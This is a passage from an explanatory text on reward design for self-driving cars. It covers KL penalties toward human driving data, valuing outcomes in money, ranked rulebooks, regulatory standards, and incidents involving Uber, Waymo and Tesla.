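| Policy | Reached the goal | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned reference | 44% | 19% | 14% |
| Self-play | 67% | 7% | 27% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 76% | 9% | 15% |

The penalty nearly halved collisions with replayed human drivers. In 50 scenarios examined by eye, Cornelisse and Vinitsky saw the regularised agents keep more distance from other vehicles and anticipate them better. The benefit was less certain when the agents drove among copies of themselves. In the main experiment, the penalty reduced collisions on new scenes from 8.9% to 6.4%, but in a smaller experiment with ten training runs per method, it was associated with more collisions, 5.0% compared with 3.3%.

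These agents trained for only 140 million steps, which took five days, and were still improving when training ended. Their collision rates were so high that it is unclear whether the penalty would still help a policy that had learned to drive well.

### A traffic model as the reference

A policy cloned from 30 minutes of driving is a crude model of human driving. *SPACeR* instead uses CAT-K, a model trained on about 500,000 Waymo scenarios to predict the movements of everyone in a scene. CAT-K takes the whole scene as input, while the driving policy has only a local view and is about fifty times smaller. The penalty, D(π‖τ), measures how far the driving policy π diverges from CAT-K's predictions τ. The agent also loses 0.75 points for a collision or for leaving the road.

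The method also tries a simpler idea, a reward of log τ(a) for each action, which is higher for actions that the reference considers likely. Its relation to the KL penalty follows from rewriting the formula:

−D(π‖τ) = E[log τ(a)] + H(π),

where the average is over the agent's own actions and H(π) is their entropy. The likelihood reward is therefore the KL penalty without its entropy term. On its own it favours the single most probable action, so an agent would always wait at a junction where people pull out 10% of the time.

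In one set of experiments, agents trained with the task reward alone scored 0.70 for realism on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Adding the likelihood reward gave 0.69, and adding the KL penalty instead gave 0.73. The score was 0.74 with the KL penalty and a task reward that only penalised collisions and leaving the road, with no reward for reaching the goal. Staying close to the reference is evidently enough to keep the agent moving, as imitation was in Waymo's method.

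In the main comparison, *SPACeR* scored 0.741, human-regularised PPO 0.716 and plain self-play 0.710, while CAT-K scored 0.766. A driving policy trained with a much smaller reference model scored 0.73, although the reference model scored only 0.64. The agent seems to take general habits from the reference and learn the rest by driving.

### Thirty minutes of human driving

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues returned to the small cloned reference and trained agents in self-play for 20 billion steps, about 140 times as many as in 2024. The reward was +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and they used D(τ‖π) with λ = 0.075. They varied only the human data, cloning references from 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of manual driving by Waymo's own drivers.

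The main test used 10,000 new scenarios with replayed human traffic. The comparison includes a similarly fine-tuned version of SMART, the traffic model that CAT-K refines. The final column gives the share of drives that reached the goal without colliding or leaving the road.

| Training | Human data | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Clean arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
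| Self-play with KL penalty | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Self-play with KL penalty | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the reward-trained driver's at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of SMART, the imitation model. SMART's training data amounts to 52 days of driving if only one car per scene is counted, but SMART also learned from the other road users, which brings the total closer to seven months.

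But the agents also left the road more than twice as often, and the share of clean arrivals hardly changed. The reward penalises collisions and leaving the road equally, so the 30-minute reference made almost no difference by the designers' own measure of success. This may still be an improvement, because hitting another car usually does more harm than clipping a kerb, but a reward of −1 for both does not reflect that difference.

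The collisions also became less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each at-fault collision changed the car's speed, which is a good predictor of injury. The share of collisions with a change above 15 mph (24 km/h), the level above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, fell from 23.3% without human data to 2.0% (about one collision) with it. The average change fell much less, from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s.

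Slower driving probably explains much of this. The self-play agents finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, while the regularised agents took 6.4. With a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, a goal reward of 1 is worth 0.68 after 3.8 seconds and 0.53 after 6.4, so the reward alone encourages the agent to hurry. The KL penalty counteracts this because people rarely drive that fast. The penalty reduced the car's average distance ahead of or behind the recorded driver from 13.3 to 5.6 m.

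Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and did not improve with more. SMART scored 0.755, although it had more at-fault collisions than the regularised agents. The score also has other known faults. *SPACeR* gives the example of a simulated car that got a low score for staying on the road and driving straight on when the recorded driver had turned into a car park.

### How much reward design remains

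Cornelisse and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid reward engineering. Their reward would be too lenient on its own. With +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, driving scores higher than staying parked as long as the car crashes in fewer than half its drives. Self-play without human data already crashed far less often than that, and the penalty for departing from human driving improved safety further without another reward term. But designers still have to make some of the other decisions they used to make in the reward.

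The main test replays recorded human traffic, so it measures how well an agent avoids cars that never brake for it, which is only part of driving with people. Policies trained directly against replayed traffic did even better on this test, with at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3%, but their rates were 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. To include traffic that reacts, Cornelisse and colleagues also tested their agents among Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) cars in the 200 scenarios with the most crossing paths.

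| Human data | At-fault collisions, replayed traffic | At-fault collisions, IDM traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| 52 days (SMART) | 2.7% | not tested |

Given standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5 points, the benefit of three hours of data is clear in replayed traffic but not in IDM traffic. In IDM traffic, the agents also no longer have fewer at-fault collisions than SMART, except perhaps with 30 hours of data, although the paper describes the margins as unchanged. Cornelisse and colleagues accept that neither kind of traffic shows how the agents would perform among real drivers.

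Designers can train a planner against a model of people that reacts to the car. In *CorrectionPlanner*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a planner by imitation, then improve it by reinforcement learning in traffic controlled by a frozen learned model. The reward is the share of the human driver's progress that the car achieves, or −1 if it collides, and a KL penalty keeps the planner near its imitation-trained version. The planner had over 20% fewer collisions than other learned planners on Waymax. Part of that gain may come from another feature, a network that predicts collisions and makes the planner revise its action. The traffic model learned its reactions from recordings, so it may react unrealistically to driving that the recordings don't contain.

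Reinforcement learning corrects many of the reference's faults. The 30-minute reference alone reached only 37% clean arrivals, compared with 96.8% for the agent trained with it. In 2024, Cornelisse and Vinitsky likewise found that replaying the recorded actions took cars off the road in over 12% of cases, partly because of noise and rounding, while their trained agents did so in 2–4%. But the agents' off-road rate rose with the weight on the penalty for departing from the reference, and Cornelisse and Vinitsky concluded that the agents still copied some bad actions.

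The formula shows why the correction is incomplete. Suppose the reference clips the kerb 1% of the time in some bend, and staying on the road is worth 1 point more. With λ = 0.075, the best policy still clips the kerb about 0.07% of the time under D(τ‖π), but practically never under D(π‖τ). Not every event counted as leaving the road is a driving fault. In the 2026 simulator, even a nearly exact reproduction of the recorded human paths was counted this way in 0.8% of cases, so some agents may be penalised for driving where people really drove.

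A single weight on the penalty for departing from human driving replaces many reward weights, but someone still has to choose it. Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values between 0.001 and 0.2 and settled on 0.06. How sensitive training is to this choice depends on the reference. In *SPACeR*, weights above 0.01 made training unstable with a cloned reference, while performance with the traffic model was similar up to a weight of 1.

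The networks in the 2026 study receive the car's own state, nearby road users and pieces of road, but not traffic lights, so the reference policy can learn to stop for a red light only by imitating the cars around it. The reward has no term for red lights either. The evidence for courtesy is videos in which the regularised agents leave larger gaps, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. Cornelisse and Vinitsky raised the general problem in 2024. They rely on imitation to supply whatever the reward leaves out, but they don't know whether a KL penalty can do that.

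**Rare dangers.** Thirty minutes of driving at 40 km/h covers 20 km and, at the average American rate, has about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including a police-reported crash. Self-play produces plenty of crashes, so the reward can teach the agent to avoid them without human examples, but it can't teach the agent what people do when an ambulance approaches or a ball rolls into the road.

In such moments the penalty may even do harm, because it applies with full weight wherever the agent goes. Where a reference lacks data, it should spread its probability over many actions, but the 2024 reference hardly did so. Its average entropy was 0.10 for the cars it had learned from and about 0.26 for others, out of a maximum of 6.48. It was therefore nearly as confident where it had no data, and the penalty pulls the agent towards these unsupported predictions. Waymo's older imitation term avoids this by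 applying only to recorded states, but it gives the agent no human guidance elsewhere.

The agents also depended on more recordings than the 30 minutes of reference driving. Self-play used the road layouts, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 Waymo scenarios, which together last 125 hours. Each destination is where the recorded road user was at the end of the scenario, so it also contains some information about human driving. With only ten scenarios, the agent trained with a 30-minute reference had an at-fault collision rate of 14%, twenty times the rate with 50,000. Cornelisse and colleagues argue that layouts, starting positions and destinations are much cheaper to collect than human driving data. They attribute the failures in difficult scenes partly to how rarely cars interact in nine-second scenarios, and suggest practising difficult scenes more often, adding drivers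 who can't see the agent, and sometimes letting the reference policy drive the other cars.

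## Whose idea of good driving the reward should follow

A KL penalty makes a car drive like the people in the recordings, and a hand-written reward makes it drive as its designers think best. Knox and colleagues list many others with a stake in the result: passengers, taxi and ride-hailing companies, manufacturers, regulators, research funders, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents, and society at large. The weight of each party's interests will differ between vehicles and regions, so they suggest that ideal reward design might need many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input. They found no research on how to measure whether a reward function serves all these parties.

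Suppose a delivery van has stopped in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. The autonomous taxi behind it can wait three minutes, squeeze past inside its own lane or cross the line. The passenger and the drivers queuing behind want it to go. The van driver, who may step out, wants it to leave plenty of room, while a cyclist coming the other way wants it to stay on its own side. The taxi's operator wants to avoid both a fine and a stranded car. The regulator wants drivers to respect the line, although the law may contain exceptions. In Britain, for example, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and safe. A reward function with a fixed penalty for touching the line would penalise the taxi even then.

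### Putting everything in money

Knox and colleagues propose expressing every outcome in money. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, summed over everyone the drive affects. Instead of inventing weights, designers could look up or estimate what people are willing to pay for each outcome.

The US Department of Transportation puts a dollar value on reducing the risk of death, which it uses to decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department also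 puts a price on travel time.

Passing the van saves the passenger three minutes, which is worth $1 if an hour of their time is worth $20. Crossing the line is then worthwhile if it adds less than a 1 in 14.2 million chance of killing someone. A full calculation would also include injuries, damage and fright, which would lower the limit.

The same method gives the death rate at which driving and parking are equally good. If a ride is worth $1 per kilometre more to the passenger than staying at home, that rate is one death per 14.2 million km. American roads see roughly one death per 130 million km, so driving would score higher than parking even for a car nine times as deadly as average. However, most passengers could take a human-driven taxi instead. Compared with the taxi, that car would add about 89 cents of risk per kilometre, so it would score lower unless it were at least that much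 cheaper or better. Designers who use money therefore still have to decide what to compare the drive with.

The total also leaves out who gains and who bears the risk. If a bus with 40 passengers is stuck behind the van, crossing the line saves $40 worth of time, and the acceptable risk rises to 1 in 355,000. The oncoming cyclist bears forty times the risk, while all the benefit goes to others. Designers could add a separate term for the division of risk, as Geisslinger and colleagues do, but there is no market price on which to base its weight.

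Government agencies have also disagreed about what value to place on a life. In 2024, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the lives of people under 18 at twice the adult figure. It withdrew the rule in February 2026. The notice (Federal Register, 2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw no sound rationale for the approach. A driving reward based on the 2024 rule would have halved the acceptable risk when only children were in danger.

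People's willingness to pay for small reductions in risk is also a poor guide to what they would accept once they know who is in danger. For example, nobody would sell their own life for $14.2 million. The method suits a policy that drives millions of times past people whom nobody can identify in advance, but it's harder to defend to the family of the cyclist.

### Ranking the rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy avoid prices by ranking rules. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), they define a rule r as a function that gives each possible drive a violation score of zero or more. A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority, which may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if

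for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

In other words, if x does worse than y on any rule, it must do better on a more important one. If every rule has its own rank, this works like alphabetical order. The comparison starts with the top rule and moves to the next only if there is a tie.

Censi and colleagues rank four rules for a car that meets a stationary vehicle. The top rule is not to get stuck, and the bottom one is to keep the path short. The two in between are to stay in the lane and to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle. The scores for the van are below, where 1 means a violation.

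| Path | Stuck | Crosses the line | Too close | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Cross the line, narrow detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Cross the line, wide detour | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

Waiting comes last under either order of the middle rules. Squeezing past is best if staying in the lane ranks higher, and the narrow detour is best if distance does. When Censi and colleagues tried both orders in their research car's planner, the car stayed in the lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other. If designers leave the two rules unranked, the rulebook still rules out waiting and the wide detour but allows either of the other two paths. A regulator could fix the top of the order in this way and leave the rest to manufacturers.

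The order can also favour the operator's interests over everyone's safety. In another test, Censi and colleagues made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner 12 m ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. At 9.5 m/s, the car could not stop in time. When all collisions had the same rank, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, which made the impact faster but not its fault.

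Under a strict ranking of rules, a tiny gain on a higher rule outweighs any loss on a lower one, a problem that prices avoid. Suppose keeping 1 m from the van ranks above staying in the lane, and squeezing past would leave 99 cm. The car then crosses the solid line to gain one centimetre. If the top rule is to minimise the probability of a collision, a reduction of one in a billion outweighs a ten-minute delay, and a car that can always lower its risk slightly by waiting might never leave. At the prices above, the delay costs $3.33 and the reduction is worth at most 1.4 cents, even if every collision is fatal.

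Thresholds limit how often a higher-ranked rule overrides the lower ones. In the planner's distance rule, the violation is zero once the car has enough room, so lower-ranked rules can decide between the remaining paths. But someone has to choose the threshold, and a car gets no credit for leaving more room than it requires. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such minimum distances from local driving while keeping the safety rules at the top. They also let designers merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which brings back trade-offs within that rank.

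nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen priority groups. They want national or global regulations, developed after public debate, to settle the priorities that concern safety and liability, because engineers should not choose them.

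### Turning a ranking into a reward

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, so designers have to convert the ranking into weights. For the van, they could subtract 4 points for getting stuck, 2 for breaking the more important of the two middle rules and 1 for breaking the other, then subtract the path length, which is always below 1. The last three penalties always total less than 4, so no combination of them can outweigh getting stuck. If the lane rule ranks above the other middle rule, squeezing past loses 1.1 points, the two detours lose 2.2 and 2.3, and waiting loses 5, which is the same order as in the rulebook.

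Weighted penalties may not match a strict ranking when outcomes are uncertain. A path might keep its distance from the van but have a 30% chance of forcing the car over the line. Its average penalty for crossing the line is 0.6 points, less than the 1 point for squeezing past the van, so the agent chooses it. A ranking by the probability of each violation would reject it. Larger weights reduce the chance of crossing that the agent will accept, but not to zero, and they make training less stable. If violations can be arbitrarily small, as with centimetres of distance, no finite set of weights reproduces a strict ranking.

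Constrained reinforcement learning comes closer to a ranking with tolerances. Designers can set one limit for collisions and another for crossing solid lines, then reward the car for making progress within those limits. The limits serve as the tolerances, and designers have to decide which one to loosen if the car cannot meet them all.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses careful and competent human drivers as a benchmark for safety. It requires a vehicle to be able to drive itself "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as those human drivers and to improve road safety overall.

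The Department for Transport published a draft of these principles in June 2026 in its public consultation *Automated Vehicles* (2026). The draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver, which is higher than that of the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. A proposed United Nations regulation on automated driving would similarly require safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The department expected the regulation to take effect in early 2027 if adopted.

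A designer can't derive a collision penalty from either phrase. The formula C = rN requires a tolerable distance N between collisions, and the department decided not to set a numerical target. It argues that early fleets will be too small to prove they meet one, that collision rates vary between types of road, and that crash statistics arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. It relies on observable behaviour instead. Some of the draft principles are easier to turn into reward terms than others.

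| Draft principle | A possible reward term | What the term leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Obey traffic laws and the Highway Code | Penalties for speeding and red lights | Exceptions and conflicts between rules |
| Control the vehicle smoothly | Penalties for jerk and harsh braking | When an emergency justifies them |
| Behave predictably | KL penalty towards careful drivers | Situations missing from the recordings |
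| Avoid a disproportionate rise in risk for any group | Estimated risk for each group | What counts as disproportionate |
| Be considerate to vulnerable people | Passing distance and speed | Whether someone at the kerb wants to cross |

The tenth principle matters most for methods that learn from people. Data from human drivers should come from comparable places and represent British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. A reference policy cloned from ordinary traffic in California would not meet several of these requirements. Designers would have to filter their recordings, and the filter would then define good driving. Filtering might bring a trained car closer to the legal standard than any change to the reward weights.

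Driving examiners could help with the rest. The British driving-test agency has adapted its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles, and the Dutch vehicle authority plans to compare automated lane keeping with a driver good enough to enter examiner training. Designers could train a reward on such assessments, as others have done with passengers' choices and raters' scores. However, examiners see too few dangerous moments to judge how bad a rare crash is.

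In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving set out 20 rules that cover more of these extreme cases. When an accident is unavoidable, the car must put protecting people ahead of protecting animals and property. It must not distinguish between people by age, sex or physical condition. Designers must not offset one victim against another, although programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable. People who take part in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

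A designer can rank injuries above property damage and keep age and sex out of the reward. Doubling the penalty for a child's death would break the commission's rule in an unavoidable crash, though a car may still slow down near a school. The ban on offsetting victims is harder to reconcile with reinforcement learning, because an expected return adds up harm to different people. The commission held that genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between two lives, cannot be standardised or programmed in an ethically unquestionable way.

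### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The rules that failed came from engineers rather than from training on a reward, but the case still shows how a choice between false alarms and missed dangers can favour some people over others.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. Its software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian crossing the road because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside crosswalks.

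The program detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. To prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms, Uber had built in a one-second delay before any hard braking, so that the car could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. By the end of the delay, a crash was unavoidable, and the program sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's weak safety management. Uber later removed the delay.

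The trade-off behind the delay fits in one line. If p is the probability that a detected hazard is real, H the harm of braking late and F the harm of braking for nothing, the car should brake at once when

pH > (1 − p)F.

If late braking for a pedestrian is 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the car should brake as soon as p exceeds about 1 in 10,000. A fixed delay stays the same whatever the values of p and H. It spares passengers and the drivers behind them from sudden stops, but it puts the risk on the person in front of the car. The safety driver was supposed to guard against that risk, but a designer can't count on someone reacting within a second after a long uneventful drive.

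A larger collision penalty would not have helped a system that failed to predict where she was going. A reward-trained policy could fail the same way if all the pedestrians in its simulator used crosswalks.

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator.

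The cars had features that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo then changed the software so that clearing the way no longer took precedence over staying stopped for the school bus.

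The correction resembles reordering the rules in a rulebook, but neither the report nor the incidents show whether Waymo's software uses ranked rules, weights or a learned reward. The incidents show that two sensible aims can coexist for a long time until a change elsewhere, here in prediction, makes them conflict.

Waymo knew of 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and no collisions. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at roughly two million miles a week, which works out to about one citation per 1.2 million miles. The share of stopped buses that the cars passed matters more to a child crossing the road than this rate does, because an average over all driving hides a failure that happens only near school buses. An expected return hides it too. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 violations by early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation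 into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo recalled the software but declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts.

By then every affected car had the new software, but the violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students, then prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account as a preliminary finding. A reward function or ranking can correct a false answer about whether the rule applies only if the car also accounts for the chance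 that the answer is wrong.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A policy trained to imitate that traffic would have learned to pass the bus too. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Human error rates are useful for judging how much danger a fault adds, but the careful and competent driver still stops for the bus.

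NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026. The agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. The inquiry is not a finding of fault. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

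### Letting the driver choose the style

Tesla gives the person in the car some choice over how it drives. Its Full Self-Driving system, which a human must supervise, offers several driving profiles. On 16 October 2025, Tesla reintroduced the "Mad Max" profile, which drives faster and more aggressively than the others. According to EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025), Tesla promoted it on social media for drivers who are running late, and drivers reported that it routinely exceeded speed limits.

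A driver might defend such a profile by saying that everyone else is speeding too. If traffic on a motorway moves at 110 km/h where the limit is 100, keeping up saves 33 seconds over 10 km, worth 18 cents at $20 an hour. At $14.2 million per life, that justifies an added risk of death of up to 1 in 78 million, or about 17% of the average American risk over that distance. By a common rule of thumb in road-safety research, fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of average speed, so the extra speed would raise the risk by 46%. On these figures, the time saved doesn't justify speeding, unless driving at the limit causes so much dangerous overtaking that it loses most of its safety advantage. The rule of thumb describes whole streams of traffic, so it can't show whether that is true for a single car.

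A passenger's preference for brisk acceleration mostly affects people inside the car, but a preference for speed also raises the risk for pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in it. A designer could let users adjust the weights on comfort and travel time while keeping the weights on other people's safety, or the speed limit, fixed.

Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA asked Tesla about the profile and stated that the human behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. That answer cannot apply to a car without a human driver. In October 2026 the agency began reviewing a petition which claims that Tesla's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. It estimates that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school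 zones*. The petition may lead to a formal investigation.

NHTSA had opened a broader investigation a week before the "Mad Max" release. According to the agency's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it covers about 2.9 million Teslas and concerns traffic violations with Full Self-Driving engaged, such as running red lights. The agency started with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and later counted 80. It twice extended Tesla's deadline for handing over crash data, the second time to 9 March 2026, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). Press coverage in October 2026 still mentioned the investigation but reported no outcome.

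The investigation began before the new profile appeared, so the profile can't explain the original 58 reports. The reports also don't show how Tesla trains its cars. A car may run a red light because its reward function gives the rule too little weight, because it copied human drivers who did the same, or because it failed to detect the light. To distinguish these causes, investigators would need the training objective and the car's record of what it detected.
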